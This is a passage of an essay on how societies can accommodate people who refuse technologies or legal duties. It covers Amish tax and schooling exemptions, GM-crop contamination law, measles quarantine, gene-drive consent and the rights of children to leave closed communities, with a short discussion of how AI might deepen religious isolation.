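The 1965 law exempted only the self-employed. Edwin Lee, an Amish farmer and carpenter, hired other Amish men and did not pay the tax on their wages, and by 1978 the government was demanding more than $27,000. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that the tax burdened Lee's faith but thought the system could not work if everyone with a religious objection could opt out. Exempting an employer would also impose the employer's religion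 on the workers, who would lose their coverage.

That second argument was weak in Lee's case, because his workers shared his faith. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, thought a wider exemption for the Amish would probably save the programme money, since they would give up benefits worth more than the taxes. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to wages when the employer and the worker both belong to qualifying sects and both have claimed it. The tax still applies when only one of them is Amish, so a non-Amish worker with an Amish employer keeps his coverage.

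### Serving without fighting

The American government needed several attempts to find a substitute for military service. The draft law of 1917 excused members of pacifist churches from combat but not from the army. About 4,000 men still refused to bear arms after they reached the camps, and courts-martial imprisoned roughly 450 of them. Many objected to wearing a uniform and obeying officers, whatever work the army gave them.

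In the Second World War, American objectors could work under civilian direction instead of serving in the military. About 12,000 men fought forest fires, conserved soil or cared for patients in mental hospitals, compared with about 10 million men drafted. They received no wages, and churches paid for most of the work camps. Roughly 6,000 other men went to prison. Most were Jehovah's Witnesses, many of whom wanted exemption as ministers.

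From 1952, objectors could take paid jobs, often in city hospitals. This suited many Mennonites but troubled the Amish, whose sons sometimes came home with new habits or did not come home. In the late 1960s, Amish leaders negotiated an arrangement that let men serve on farms.

Alternative service such as nursing meets only part of the draft's purpose, because it doesn't defend the country. It does answer the complaint that objectors stay comfortably at home while others give up two years of their lives. It also deters people who don't much mind the original duty from claiming an exemption, far more strongly than a compulsory counselling visit does. A similar duty for vaccine refusers could answer Giubilini's argument about fair shares, but planting trees, for example, wouldn't protect an infant in a nursery from an unvaccinated child.

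### When a substitute is likely to work

A substitute is easiest to defend when both sides can measure whether it serves the purpose. For example, Congress can count taxes and benefits. Minnesota lost court cases over buggies, and later over gray water, largely because it had not measured the danger it was trying to prevent.

It also helps if the refusers can enforce their own promises. An Amish church can discipline members who break its rules, so an agreement with its leaders has some force. Parents who sign school waivers in Michigan have no such leaders, so each would have to make a separate promise. But church discipline can also prevent a settlement. Ohio police stopped an Amish driver who said he would have fitted the light, but his bishop wouldn't let him.

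A substitute that turns out to be worse than the original duty does less damage if few people take it up. The number matters less when the substitute is valuable in itself. In 1972, more Americans won objector status than the government drafted. Around the year 2000, more than 100,000 young Germans a year were doing civilian service, and hospitals and care homes had come to rely on it. Social Security could not have absorbed refusal on that scale so easily, because it needs workers' taxes to pay current pensioners.

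### Why measles is harder

A buggy can be made visible without an orange triangle, but a child who has never had measles can get lasting immunity only from the vaccine or the disease. When parents object to vaccination itself, removing the part of the rule they object to would also remove the part that makes it effective.

Some parents have a narrower objection, such as the Perrys' concern about fetal cells. In the combined American vaccine, that concern applies to the rubella component but not to the measles component, which manufacturers grow in chick embryo cells. Merck sold a measles-only vaccine in the United States until 2009. If it were available again, parents whose only objection was to fetal cells could use it to protect their children and their children's classmates from measles, though not from rubella.

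For everyone else, the possible substitutes are notification (reporting illness at once) and quarantine (keeping exposed people at home for 21 days). Both depend on timing. People usually become infectious about ten days after catching measles, and the rash appears about four days later. If a family reports the first rash the same day, health workers have roughly six days to find anyone the patient infected during the previous four days before those people become infectious too. If the family never calls a doctor, those six days will have passed before anyone starts looking.

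In the imaginary town, each early case among the 5,000 refusers infects 12 others. Quarantine would have to prevent more than 11 of those 12 infections to make the outbreak shrink, which would be hard for large families in small houses. But quarantine can substantially protect the neighbours even when it doesn't protect the refusers' own children. If it prevented only 80 percent of the infections that refusers pass directly to outsiders, those infections would fall from about 150 to 30, and the total among outsiders would fall from about 176 to 35.

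The agreement has to be in place before a measles outbreak. A church could keep a list of unvaccinated households, choose someone to call the health department, and promise that exposed members will stay home. In return, the county could deliver groceries and replace lost wages. Replacing three weeks of wages for a carpenter who earns $200 a day would cost the county $3,000, less than a quarter of what New York City spent on each measles case. But the county would be paying exposed people, who usually outnumber patients. The agreement also might not stop an outbreak, since the Ephrata school's prompt call did not stop Pennsylvania's.

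## Protecting refusers from their neighbours' technology

An exemption can't help an organic farmer who refuses genetically modified (GM) crops, just as it couldn't help the village facing a gene drive. The farmer needs his neighbour's GM crops kept off his land. A government can require a minimum distance between GM and organic crops, make the neighbour pay for any damage, set up a compensation fund, ban GM crops locally, or forbid planting them until the people affected have agreed.

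### Distance

In 2010 Michael Baxter planted GM canola near Kojonup, Western Australia, beside the organic farm of Steve and Sue Marsh. He left a 5-metre strip free of GM plants, as the seed company Monsanto advised, and a 20-metre road separated the farms, according to Allens' *Food Law Bulletin* (2015). In November he cut the crop and left it on the ground to dry, and wind carried some of the cut plants across the road. The Marshes' certifier withdrew organic status from 70 percent of their farm, and they lost A$85,000 in income.

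Germany requires far wider gaps, with GM maize at least 150 metres from ordinary maize and 300 metres from organic maize (GMO Journal, *Germany's GM Crop Restrictions Upheld In Court*, 2010). A 300-metre strip takes up 30 hectares per kilometre of shared boundary, compared with half a hectare for a 5-metre strip. The adopter can still grow ordinary crops on the strip, so he loses only the extra profit from the GM variety.

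The Marshes first asked a court to keep GM canola 2 kilometres from their farm, a buffer of 200 hectares for each kilometre of boundary. They later reduced the distance to 1 kilometre, and finally asked only for a ban on swathing in the adjoining paddocks. The judge refused because they had offered no evidence that any of these restrictions would work.

The right distance depends on how the material travels. Germany's distances are meant for pollen, which thins out with distance from the field, but the Marshes' problem was whole seed heads blown by a strong wind. Baxter could have prevented it by harvesting the standing crop directly, which leaves no cut plants on the ground. That might have cost him less than a wide buffer.

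### Liability

The Marshes sued Baxter and lost in 2014. The trial judge, Kenneth Martin, found that GM canola could not pollinate their wheat, barley or oats, and that the certifier had misapplied its own standard. The Marshes lost their appeal in 2015, by two judges to one, and Australia's High Court refused to hear the case.

The appeal majority held that the Marshes had put their land to an "abnormally sensitive use", so Baxter had no duty to farm differently for their sake (Lederman and Mainland, 2015, *Organic farmer loses WA Court appeal against GMO crop neighbour*). It made no difference that the organic farm was there first, or that he knew what its certifier required.

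The majority reached this result partly by describing the two farms at different levels of detail. They called Baxter's activity "canola farming", which was common in the district, but the Marshes' activity organic farming, which was rare. Describing both broadly would have made them ordinary crop farmers, while describing both narrowly would have made both uses unusual, since farmers were growing GM canola in Western Australia for the first time that year. Carmel McLure, the dissenting judge, relied on GM canola being new to the state and would have ruled for the Marshes.

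The High Court of Australia has since made this choice of description more important. In *Hunt Leather Pty Ltd v Transport for NSW* (2025), a dispute over the building of Sydney's light rail, three of the five judges held that someone whose land use is not "common and ordinary" can be liable for substantially disrupting a neighbour's ordinary use, even if they take care. (A statute can authorise the disruption.) But a neighbour whose use is unusual has to put up with the effects of ordinary uses.

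This rule helps refusers only while a technology is new. GM canola in Western Australia grew from 86,000 hectares in 2010 to 337,000 in 2015, according to Monsanto figures that Allens cites. A crop that was unusual when Baxter planted it could soon be ordinary, and the Marshes' legal position would get worse even though they had changed nothing.

#### The German rule

A German farmer whose GM crop causes a neighbour substantial damage has to pay compensation even if he followed all the planting rules. If several farmers could have caused the damage and nobody can tell which one did, each is liable. A register lists where GM crops are growing, so the neighbour can identify possible sources.

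Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld these rules. Its *Application for judicial review in the matter of the Genetic Engineering Act* (2010) explains that GM material is difficult or impossible to recall once it spreads, and that scientists had not settled its long-term effects. The judges also thought strict liability helped give both producers and consumers a real choice.

The German Farmers' Association called the risks "incalculable and uninsurable" and advised against planting GM crops, according to *Germany's top court upholds restrictive GM crops law* (2010). If adopters can't predict or insure against what they might owe, liability can work much like a ban. Germany has had no commercial GM crops since 2012, although bans on particular varieties and public hostility probably contributed more to that than liability did.

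The Marshes might not have won a suit in Germany, but they might never have needed to bring one. Their certifier tolerated no GM material, while the European threshold is 0.9 percent and the American one is 5 percent, according to Allens. Refusers are entitled to set themselves as strict a standard as they like, but it is harder to argue that their neighbours must guarantee it, since a group could then restrict everyone nearby just by tightening its own rules.

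### Compensation funds

Even a refuser with a good case may not be able to afford to sue. *Contamination of Farms by Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (Paull, 2019), which takes the organic farmers' side, puts the legal costs of the Marsh case at about A$2 million, more than 23 times the Marshes' financial loss. It also reports that Monsanto covered Baxter's costs.

Denmark set up a fund in 2004 to compensate farmers whose harvests are mixed with a neighbour's genetically modified (GM) crops, so that they don't have to sue. Steen Bonde, a Danish agriculture official, described it to the Parliament of Western Australia's *Inquiry into Mechanisms for Compensation for Economic Loss to Farmers* (2018). GM growers must take a training course, tell their neighbours what they plan to plant, and pay 100 kroner a hectare (about A$22). A neighbour who suspects that GM crops have mixed with their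 own asks the government to test the harvest. Inspectors can take samples within three days, and testing takes about another week. If more than 0.9 percent of the crop is GM, the fund pays the difference between its price with and without a GM label. Organic farmers can also claim for the period before they can sell their crops as organic again.

The neighbour's field must be no farther from the GM crop than 1.5 times the required planting distance. In Bonde's example for maize, the limit was 225 metres (150 plus 75).

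After the fund pays the neighbour, the government will try to recover the money from the farmer whose crop spread, according to FoodNavigator's *EC approves Danish GM compensation scheme* (2005). The neighbour gets paid without suing, leaving the lawsuit to the state.

| | Who bears the loss | What the refuser must prove | What he may still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | The refuser, unless he wins in court | That the neighbour was careless or interfered unreasonably | The whole loss and the legal costs |
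| Germany | The adopter | Substantial damage from GM material | Losses the law doesn't recognise |
| Denmark | The fund, then the adopter | More than 0.9% GM material in a crop close enough to the source | Losses beyond the price difference, such as a lost customer |

The Danish fund would probably not have paid the Marshes, because the canola landed among other crops and did not change them. It has not paid anyone. When Bonde testified in 2018, nobody had grown GM crops commercially in Denmark, so no one knew how well the fund would work.

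Western Australia's inquiry considered a levy on the GM industry but recommended no change in 2019, because it found little evidence of economic loss and doubted that a state could legally impose the levy. The legal objection is fair, but the scarcity of losses is not a good reason to reject a levy, because a fund with few claims would cost little. At the Danish rate, a levy on the state's 337,000 hectares of GM canola in 2015 would have raised about A$7.4 million a year. That would have covered 87 losses as large as the Marshes', so a much lower fee would have been enough.

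### Local bans

Western Australia had banned commercial GM crops under a 2003 law, but in 2010 the state government exempted canola with a single ministerial order, removing a protection the Marshes had relied on. It repealed the law in 2016. South Australia lifted its own ban on the mainland in 2020 but kept it on Kangaroo Island, where the sea keeps out pollen and windblown seed. Since 2015, EU member states have been able to ban GM crops on their own territory, even crops the EU has approved.

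#### A zone for a telescope

Some of the best evidence on local bans comes from Green Bank, West Virginia, where a radio telescope picks up radio waves from space so faint that a nearby Wi-Fi router can drown them out. In 1956 the state banned running electrical equipment that interferes with the telescope anywhere within two miles of it, and set looser limits out to ten miles. Two years later, federal regulators created the 13,000-square-mile National Radio Quiet Zone around this area.

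Most people in the larger zone have mobile phones and Wi-Fi. Only operators of permanent, fixed transmitters such as phone towers must coordinate with the observatory, according to Green Bank Observatory's *WiFi in the “Quiet Zone” FAQs*. The observatory advises on these transmitters but cannot grant or refuse a federal licence.

The rule against Wi-Fi near the Green Bank telescope gradually broke down. The West Virginia Legislature's *Radio Astronomy Zoning Act* (1956) sets a fine of only $50, plus $50 for each day a person knowingly keeps the equipment running after the county prosecutor sends written notice. Observatory patrols can only ask residents to switch equipment off. Stewart's *GBO modifies Wi-Fi restriction* (2026) reports that routers spread for more than a decade despite the rule. The observatory's director, Anthony Remijan, complained that people who obeyed the rule went without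 Wi-Fi while others "did whatever they wanted", according to This Week in Amateur Radio's *Wi-Fi Being Allowed Near Green Bank Observatory for First Time Ever* (2025).

In August 2025 the observatory relaxed part of the rule. Residents within ten miles may now use Wi-Fi at 2.4 gigahertz, which was already the noisiest frequency, but not at 5 or 6 gigahertz, which are still fairly quiet. The local school must switch off its routers after hours. This seems a sensible concession, because a rule is more likely to last if people can obey it without giving up the internet.

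The rules for towers have held up better, partly because a phone tower with an owner, a licence and a fixed address is easier to regulate than a router that can sit unnoticed in a living room. But those rules are under pressure too, and the zone will not keep local support for long if it leaves ambulances out of contact, however valuable the astronomy. *Pendleton County leaders want an end to Radio Quiet Zone* (WV MetroNews, 2024) reports that county leaders wanted the zone abolished because it had made emergency radio much more expensive. Young's *Federal Data Shows Emergency Communication Woes For 2 W.Va. Counties* (2026) reports that the limits still make it very hard for emergency crews in two counties to communicate. The observatory has let emergency services exceed its limits at some frequencies.

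Chris De Pree, a radio astronomer at the observatory, told Stewart that the zone "could not be created today". In the 1950s people had to give up very little for it, because nobody had a router. Refusers who want a protected place therefore have a strong reason to ask for it early.

A small group of people who believe that wireless signals make them ill have moved to Green Bank, according to EHN's *Electrosensitive people find refuge in town without cell service*. Controlled experiments have not shown that the signals cause their symptoms, but these people are refusers who found a place where their neighbours' use of wireless devices was restricted. The restrictions existed to protect the radio telescope, so once astronomers could tolerate Wi-Fi, the newcomers had no separate right to object to it.

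### People nobody can ask

A consent rule forbids anyone to introduce a technology until the people it would affect have agreed. This is the strongest protection for refusers, but it works only if somebody can ask them. The Sentinelese, perhaps 50 to 200 people on North Sentinel Island in the Indian Ocean, have shot arrows at many landing parties, and outsiders don't speak their language. They may be refusing contact because of what earlier visitors did, and may have no view of modern technology.

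Their fear would be well founded. In 1880 the British officer Maurice Vidal Portman took an elderly couple and four children from the island to the colonial settlement at Port Blair. They all fell ill and the couple died, so he sent the children back with presents. People who have lived apart for generations have little or no immunity to common infections such as influenza and measles. In Peru, roughly half the Nahua people died within a few years of meeting loggers in the mid-1980s.

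India ended its gift-giving visits to North Sentinel in the 1990s and forbids anyone to come within five nautical miles. The rule has kept out settlers, loggers and tourist boats, but not everyone. In 2006 the islanders killed two fishermen whose boat had drifted ashore, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary who had paid fishermen to take him there. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed briefly and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke. Police arrested him afterwards, but he could already have introduced an infection. Penalties can deter later visitors, but only a patrol can stop someone who tries to land anyway.

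Brazil's Indigenous agency, FUNAI, has had a policy of avoiding contact with isolated peoples since 1987. It can order outsiders to stay off their land, but many of these orders are temporary, and a hostile government can let them lapse. One order protected a man who lived alone in about 80 square kilometres of forest until his death in 2022. He was alone because outsiders who wanted the land had killed the rest of his people, yet ranchers complained that the area was too large for one man.

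Peru sets aside reserves for isolated peoples, but its 2006 law allows the state to extract resources inside them when it declares a public need. The Camisea project, which supplies much of the country's natural gas, operates partly inside a reserve where the Nahua and other peoples live. The reserves also don't always cover everywhere these peoples go. The Mashco Piro, in the south-east, have appeared near logging camps outside their reserve, and some of these encounters have been fatal.

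The anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in *Science* in 2015 that leaving isolated peoples alone is not a safe policy, because loggers, miners and missionaries will reach them anyway, and very small groups may die out even without contact. They wanted governments to make planned contact, with doctors who would stay long-term. Opponents replied that contact can't be undone, that governments often fail to provide the doctors, and that these peoples have made it fairly clear they want to be left alone.

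Both sides have a point, but a government can keep medical teams ready for accidental contact without starting any itself. A case from Brazil's Envira River in 2014 supports this kind of preparation more than it supports seeking contact. A group came out of the forest and caught influenza, and a medical team treated them and they recovered.

### Gene drives

A village would achieve little by refusing a gene drive that its neighbours had released. An animal normally passes on one of its two copies of a gene, chosen at random. A gene drive on one copy cuts the other, and the cell repairs the cut by copying in the drive, so whichever copy the animal passes on carries it.

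Let q be the share of gene copies that lack the drive. If the copying always works, an animal passes on a drive-free copy only if it received one from both parents. In a population that mates at random, where the drive does its carriers no harm, each generation therefore squares the share:

q in the next generation = q²

Suppose migrating mosquitoes bring the drive into 1 percent of the gene copies in the objecting village, so q starts at 0.99.

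| Generations later | Share of copies with the drive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 28% |
| 7 | 72% |
| 9 | 99% |

With ordinary inheritance, the share would stay at about 1 percent. Mosquitoes can produce nine generations in well under a year. Real drives would be slower because copying sometimes fails, carriers may be weaker, and some mosquitoes may develop resistance, but the village would still have no choice.

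#### Esvelt's proposals

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helped propose CRISPR-based gene drives in 2014 and has since become one of the strongest critics of releasing them carelessly. In 2017, he and the geneticist Neil Gemmell warned that a standard drive would probably spread to most populations of the target species worldwide. A drive against invasive rats in New Zealand could kill rats in countries where they are native. Esvelt said he had made a mistake by suggesting earlier that conservationists might use such drives.

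He thinks scientists should publish their plans before they begin laboratory work, while the people affected can still change them. He tried this on the American islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard, where he proposed releasing mice resistant to the bacterium that causes Lyme disease. He took the idea to public meetings first and promised to stop if the islanders said no. Many residents wanted the mice to carry only genes from their own species, and his team designed the project accordingly. It doesn't use a gene drive, and the sea would keep most of the mice on the islands.

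A community gives this kind of consent as a whole, so its members can't each decide for themselves. If the islanders approved the mice, a resident who had voted against the plan would still have the mice in the garden.

For mainland regions, Esvelt and his colleagues designed the *daisy-chain drive*, which is meant to stop spreading on its own. It splits the drive into parts A, B and C. Part C makes B spread and B makes A spread, but nothing makes C spread. Animals inherit C normally, and because it slightly weakens them, it gradually disappears. B then stops spreading, and A stops after it. A longer chain lasts longer and reaches further. The design could let one region act without deciding for a whole continent, provided that the parts never recombine into a drive that sustains itself, and only careful testing can show how likely that is.

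Consent also has to come from the right level of government. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government shut down Target Malaria, a research project that had just released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive, although the villagers at the release site had agreed to the release. For a standard gene drive, one national government's approval would not be enough, because mosquitoes cross borders. In 2018 the countries in the UN biodiversity treaty agreed that developers should seek the consent of affected Indigenous peoples and local communities "where appropriate", which gives governments wide discretion.

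### When a veto is unfair

Distance and local bans protect refusers only where a boundary contains the technology's effects, as the sea around Kangaroo Island does well and a 20-metre road did poorly. Liability requires tracing the harm to a particular adopter, though the German rule on multiple suspects relaxes this. A compensation fund can pay once the technology that did the damage is identified, even if the adopter is not. If the effects cross every boundary and money can't repair the harm, the only protection left for refusers is a veto.

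Giving every community a veto would effectively ban almost any large project. If a release needed the agreement of 50 communities and each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, all 50 would agree only about 8 percent of the time. Blocking a convenience would do little harm, but malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, and a veto on a gene drive that worked would leave children there at risk.

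The case for a veto is strongest when refusers could lose their lives or their whole society and others would give up little, as on North Sentinel Island, where nobody needs to land. Peru's gas is harder to judge because millions of people use it, but lower electricity bills are a poor reason to expose a few hundred people to an infection that could kill half of them. The case for a veto is much weaker when the refusers' loss is small or follows mainly from a standard they set for themselves. The Marshes could reasonably claim A$85,000, but not a veto over what a whole district could plant.

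It also matters whether the adopters could leave the refusers out. Suppose malaria kills 60 children a year across 100 villages of equal size, and a gene drive would end those deaths wherever it was used. One village refuses. If the only available drive spreads without limit, a veto would allow all 60 deaths a year to continue. With a self-limiting drive, the region could leave out the objecting village and two neighbouring ones as a buffer, and still save about 58 children a year. Some of the children who still died would be from the buffer villages, where parents wanted the drive, so those villages should get bed nets, vaccines and clinics first. Developers who could build the self-limiting drive but choose the unlimited one because it is cheaper have a weak complaint if one village stops them.

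## Protecting children and members who want to leave

When a village refuses a gene drive, it decides for everyone who lives there, including people who wanted the release and children too young to have an opinion. The same thing happens whenever a government makes an arrangement with a whole community. Amish leaders can speak for their church, but they can't tell a county whether a two-year-old would want to be vaccinated against measles or what a 14-year-old will want to be at 30.

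Amish belief gives a reason to consider children separately. The Amish baptise adults because they think people must choose to join the church, so a child in an Amish home is not yet a member. An exemption that covers the child depends on the parents' choice alone. A fair arrangement therefore has to ensure that children reach adulthood healthy and able to choose for themselves. It also has to protect *exit*, adult members' real ability to leave if they change their minds.

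### How far parents may decide

In December 1941, nine-year-old Betty Simmons stood on a street corner in Brockton, Massachusetts, holding up Jehovah's Witness magazines, with her aunt and guardian, Sarah Prince, nearby. Massachusetts did not let girls under 18 sell magazines in the street, and a court fined Prince. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld her convictions in *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), although it accepted that the same ban would be unconstitutional for adults. It reasoned that parents may become martyrs themselves but may not "make martyrs of their children" before the children are old enough to choose.

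The majority also wrote that religious freedom does not include a right to expose a child to infectious disease, ill health or death. That principle matters a great deal for vaccines, but the case was about magazines, and the justices limited their ruling to its facts. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, saw no sign that preaching beside her aunt had harmed Betty, and would have required the state to prove a grave and immediate danger. The majority's principle applies much more clearly to measles than to street preaching, because measles can kill a child.

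Betty had wanted to go preaching with her aunt, Prince. She and the other children cried when Prince first told them to stay home, and she testified that preaching was her way of worshipping God. The majority let the state overrule both Betty and Prince.

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he gave more weight to the children's wishes. He agreed that Frieda Yoder's father should win, since Frieda, 15, had testified that high school went against her own beliefs. But nobody had asked Barbara Miller, 15, or Vernon Yutzy, 14, for their views, and Douglas wanted the Wisconsin courts to hear from them before excusing their fathers. He argued that a child without further schooling might never become "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and that courts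 already listened to much younger children in custody disputes.

The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and had never claimed that any of the children wanted to attend high school. It left open what a court should do if one did. It added that parents of other faiths don't generally consult their teenagers before choosing a church school. But a teenager who stops at eighth grade has to catch up before applying to college, unlike one who finishes a Catholic high school.

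Douglas's hearing would have protected only children brave enough to speak against their parents' wishes. Vernon would have had to tell a judge that he wanted to go to high school, knowing that his answer could get his father fined, and then go home with his father. A private interview would have made it easier for him to answer honestly, but he still wouldn't have known what high school was like. Infants can't express a view, so someone else has to decide which risks their parents may take.

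### Whether freedom to leave is enough

Kukathas (2003), in *The liberal archipelago*, would keep the state out of most of these decisions. He bases a free society on freedom of association. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains the book's central metaphor, in which society is a sea and its communities are islands. Each island sets its own rules, however illiberal, and people who object can leave. Kukathas calls leaving the individual's only fundamental right, according to *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’* (Fagan, 2006). He distrusts state intervention because people disagree deeply about how to live, and a state that corrects a community's morals has to impose somebody else's.

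Kukathas sets a low bar for the right to leave. *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat 2021) describes his example of Fatima, a wife and mother who has never wanted to leave her village. Kukathas considers her free because nobody would stop her, even if she doesn't know that leaving is possible. He also denies that it is always wrong to give people more to lose by leaving, since an employer does this by raising their pay. But he concedes that his system would leave children "at the mercy of their groups".

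This concession weakens the theory for adults too. A six-year-old can't leave, and what the community teaches her over the next twelve years will largely determine whether she can leave at 18.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin answered earlier versions of this argument in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that the members with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. A community that takes girls out of school, marries them young and teaches them to obey gives them a reason to leave while depriving them of the education and confidence to do so. Cannold, in *Multiculturalism and Feminism*, retells Okin's story of a 17-year-old whose parents had arranged a marriage that would stop her finishing high school. The plan tormented her, but when a teacher suggested resisting it, she said her religion required her to think of her parents first. Okin therefore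 wanted communities to guarantee "realistic" rights of exit.

Kukathas (2001), in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?*, agrees with Okin that tolerating such groups can conflict with women's interests, but disagrees with her about what outsiders may do about it.

Baccarini and Perhat agree with Okin's conclusion. They imagine Meliha, who hates her life but doesn't know that any other is available. Telling her about other communities would not be enough if she had no skills and would be destitute when she arrived. Their example shows why the comparison with an employer is weak, since a pay rise makes staying more attractive, whereas keeping Meliha ignorant makes leaving worse.

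Skills and money can't remove every obstacle to leaving. Fagan describes research on abused Hindu wives in the Netherlands, who had the same legal right to divorce as other women. Many had grown up believing that a woman's standing depends on her marriage, and leaving could disgrace their families and cut them off from their community. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* (2022) argues that women and girls often can't or don't want to leave because they would have to give up everyone they know, and that they rarely benefit when the state jails their relatives.

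### What Amish departures show

Both sides can find support in the Amish record. Around 15 percent of people born Amish leave, so many of them clearly can. Cory Anderson said in an interview with Penn State that even fewer seem to have left in recent years, and that those who do tend to stay close to Amish populations. They may keep a job and some contact with relatives, in which case they lose much less than Okin's argument might suggest.

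According to MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, under 6 percent of young people leave the more traditional groups, compared with about half in the most progressive ones. Children in the traditional groups may be more content, but Donald Kraybill, who studies the Amish, points out that these groups also tend to live in secluded places, where the outside world can seem distant and intimidating. Leaving is a much smaller change for young people in a progressive group, who can move to a similar church that allows cars.

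Retention rates alone can't show which explanation is right. Suppose 6 of every 100 young people leave a strict church. Those 6 may be the only ones who wanted to leave, or 30 may have wanted to and only 6 managed it. The church keeps 94 percent in both cases, but in the second, 24 of those who stayed had wanted to leave.

Changes over time provide a slightly better test. If ignorance of the outside world keeps people Amish, more should leave when they start working among outsiders. In the Geauga settlement in Ohio, most men moved from farming to wage labour, yet the share of children who left the church fell from about 30 percent to 5 percent between the generations born in 1928 and 1967. This suggests that seclusion is not the only reason people stay. In Lancaster County, however, the same change in work seems to have coincided with more departures.

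Wisconsin gave the *Yoder* court no figures on how many people left the Amish, but Justice Douglas cited a Pennsylvania church that had lost 30 percent of its members and reports of losses up to 50 percent elsewhere. How people who left would manage deserved more attention than it got.

#### Baptism and shunning

The easiest time to leave an Amish church is before baptism, because the churches shun members who break their baptismal promise but not young people who never made it. Most decide whether to be baptised in their late teens or early twenties, after eight years of school and often without having lived anywhere else. The choice is voluntary, but they must be baptised to marry in the church, and Anderson says the Amish marry at around 21. A young person who wants to marry an Amish partner is therefore deciding about the marriage as well as the faith.

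Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth* notes that some members leave after baptism. They usually face harsher consequences than those who leave before it. Relatives may refuse to eat at the same table as them or accept anything from their hands. Confessing would end the shunning, but that doesn't help someone who no longer believes.

Saloma Miller Furlong describes violence in her Ohio family in *Why I Left the Amish* (2011). She left at 20, went back after people from her community came to fetch her, and later left for good. Torah Bontrager ran away at 15 and now campaigns against the *Yoder* decision. Both eventually graduated from college, so an eighth-grade education doesn't make higher education impossible. But people who write memoirs or run campaigns are unusual. Someone who left and is content building houses near his parents may never publish anything, and neither may someone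 who tried to leave, ran out of money and went home.

### Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000

The Amish have never been completely secluded, because they trade with their neighbours and see how they live. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in "Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000" that AI could make complete seclusion possible for any community that wants to protect its beliefs.

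In his scenario, he assumes that the world avoids several larger dangers. AI systems do roughly what people want, no one person or company takes control, and governments share the new wealth so that nobody has to work. Governments don't force people to hear other views, but they don't allow total isolation either.

The outside world then becomes more frightening. AI produces media that is extremely good at holding attention, and new social movements use AI to test their messages far faster than people can. Today a manipulator might find it worthwhile to study a billionaire for months, but cheap AI labour would make it worthwhile to study everyone that closely. A stranger who flirts with you might be following a plan that took an AI system the equivalent of years of work. Parents would have good reason to want to shield their children from all this.

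AI makes it easier for closed communities to isolate their members. An AI system could write thousands of engaging novels that fit a church's beliefs, teach children advanced calculus but not evolution, and read every message they send. Isolation now often leaves these children with worse jobs, but that disadvantage disappears if nobody needs a job. If medicine also ends ageing, the same elders could run a church for a thousand years.

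If 85 percent of each Amish generation stays, as now, a family line traced through one child per generation has about a 20 percent chance of remaining in the community for ten generations (0.85¹⁰). If AI raised retention to 99 percent, that chance would be about 90 percent. The community might survive at either rate, but far fewer of its descendants would ever live outside it at the higher one.

Optimists reply that people would not choose this if they thought carefully. Given enough time and evidence, they would notice that rocks are older than their church teaches and would want their beliefs to change. Shlegeris thinks the optimists wrongly assume that everyone shares the values of a few unusually reflective people. He expects that if an AI system told devout Christians their faith was unfounded, most would keep their faith and switch to a system that agreed with them.

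He is probably right about many adults whose identity depends on a belief, but his answer doesn't justify letting them decide for their children, who have no settled belief to protect. The result of the optimists' test also depends on the age at which a person is asked. A newborn with every option open might, if able to reflect, want to learn about the outside world, while the same person at 50 might be horrified by the idea.

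The homeschoolers in this scenario refuse outside ideas but adopt AI enthusiastically. A community that refused AI itself would find it harder to keep its children isolated, because it would have no AI to tutor them or monitor messages. But its young people might leave without ever having used the technology that everyone outside relies on. Amodei fears that people who opt out of AI could become an underclass, which is more troubling for these children because they did not make that choice themselves.

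### Safeguards and their costs

Medical care comes first because a child who dies of measles never gets to choose whether to stay in the community. Courts already override parents to save a child's life, as when they order a blood transfusion. Vaccination is a harder case because each child's risk is small until an outbreak starts. The main objection to forcing it is that frightened parents may avoid doctors altogether, even when their children are seriously ill. It seems better to reserve court orders for grave and immediate danger, offer vaccines at home, and let older teenagers consent to vaccination themselves. Younger children would still depend on their parents to have them vaccinated.

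A minimum education would make leaving more realistic. Before the *Yoder* trial, the parents' lawyer suggested that Wisconsin adopt a plan Pennsylvania already used. Under it, Amish teenagers spent three hours a week in an Amish vocational school, studying English, mathematics, health and social studies, and did farm and household work the rest of the time. Wisconsin's school superintendent rejected the plan because it was not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling. Wisconsin lost in court, but the ruling still allowed states to set reasonable standards for Amish vocational education, so Wisconsin could have adopted a similar plan afterwards.

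The Amish object that high school would draw their children away, and an expert witness in *Yoder* predicted that it would eventually destroy their community. That is unlikely if the only effect is that more young people leave. If each couple has five children, a church keeps its numbers steady when two of them, or 40 percent, stay (slightly more, since some people die young or never marry). Even if retention fell from 85 to 60 percent, each generation would still be about one and a half times the size of the last. A better objection is that high school might change what the remaining members are like.

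Justice Byron White, who voted with the *Yoder* majority, thought the state had a legitimate interest in giving children an option besides their parents' way of life. Passing ordinary tests might not give them that option in Shlegeris's scenario, because a child could pass calculus and still know nothing about how other people live. The required lessons would have to cover that too.

People who leave also need money for rent and food. Getting it is hardest for those leaving communities that own everything in common. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), Canada's Supreme Court refused to give expelled members of a Hutterite farming colony a share of its assets. Amish families own their property privately, but a teenager who leaves may still have no savings.

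Offering $10,000 to each young person who leaves the Amish would cost governments about $12.6 million a year if about 8,400 reach the age of decision annually and 15 percent leave. Churches could fairly complain that the state was paying their children to go. Giving the same amount to everyone raised Amish when they turn 21 would answer that complaint, but it would cost $84 million a year, and some of those who stayed might feel obliged to hand the money to their parents.

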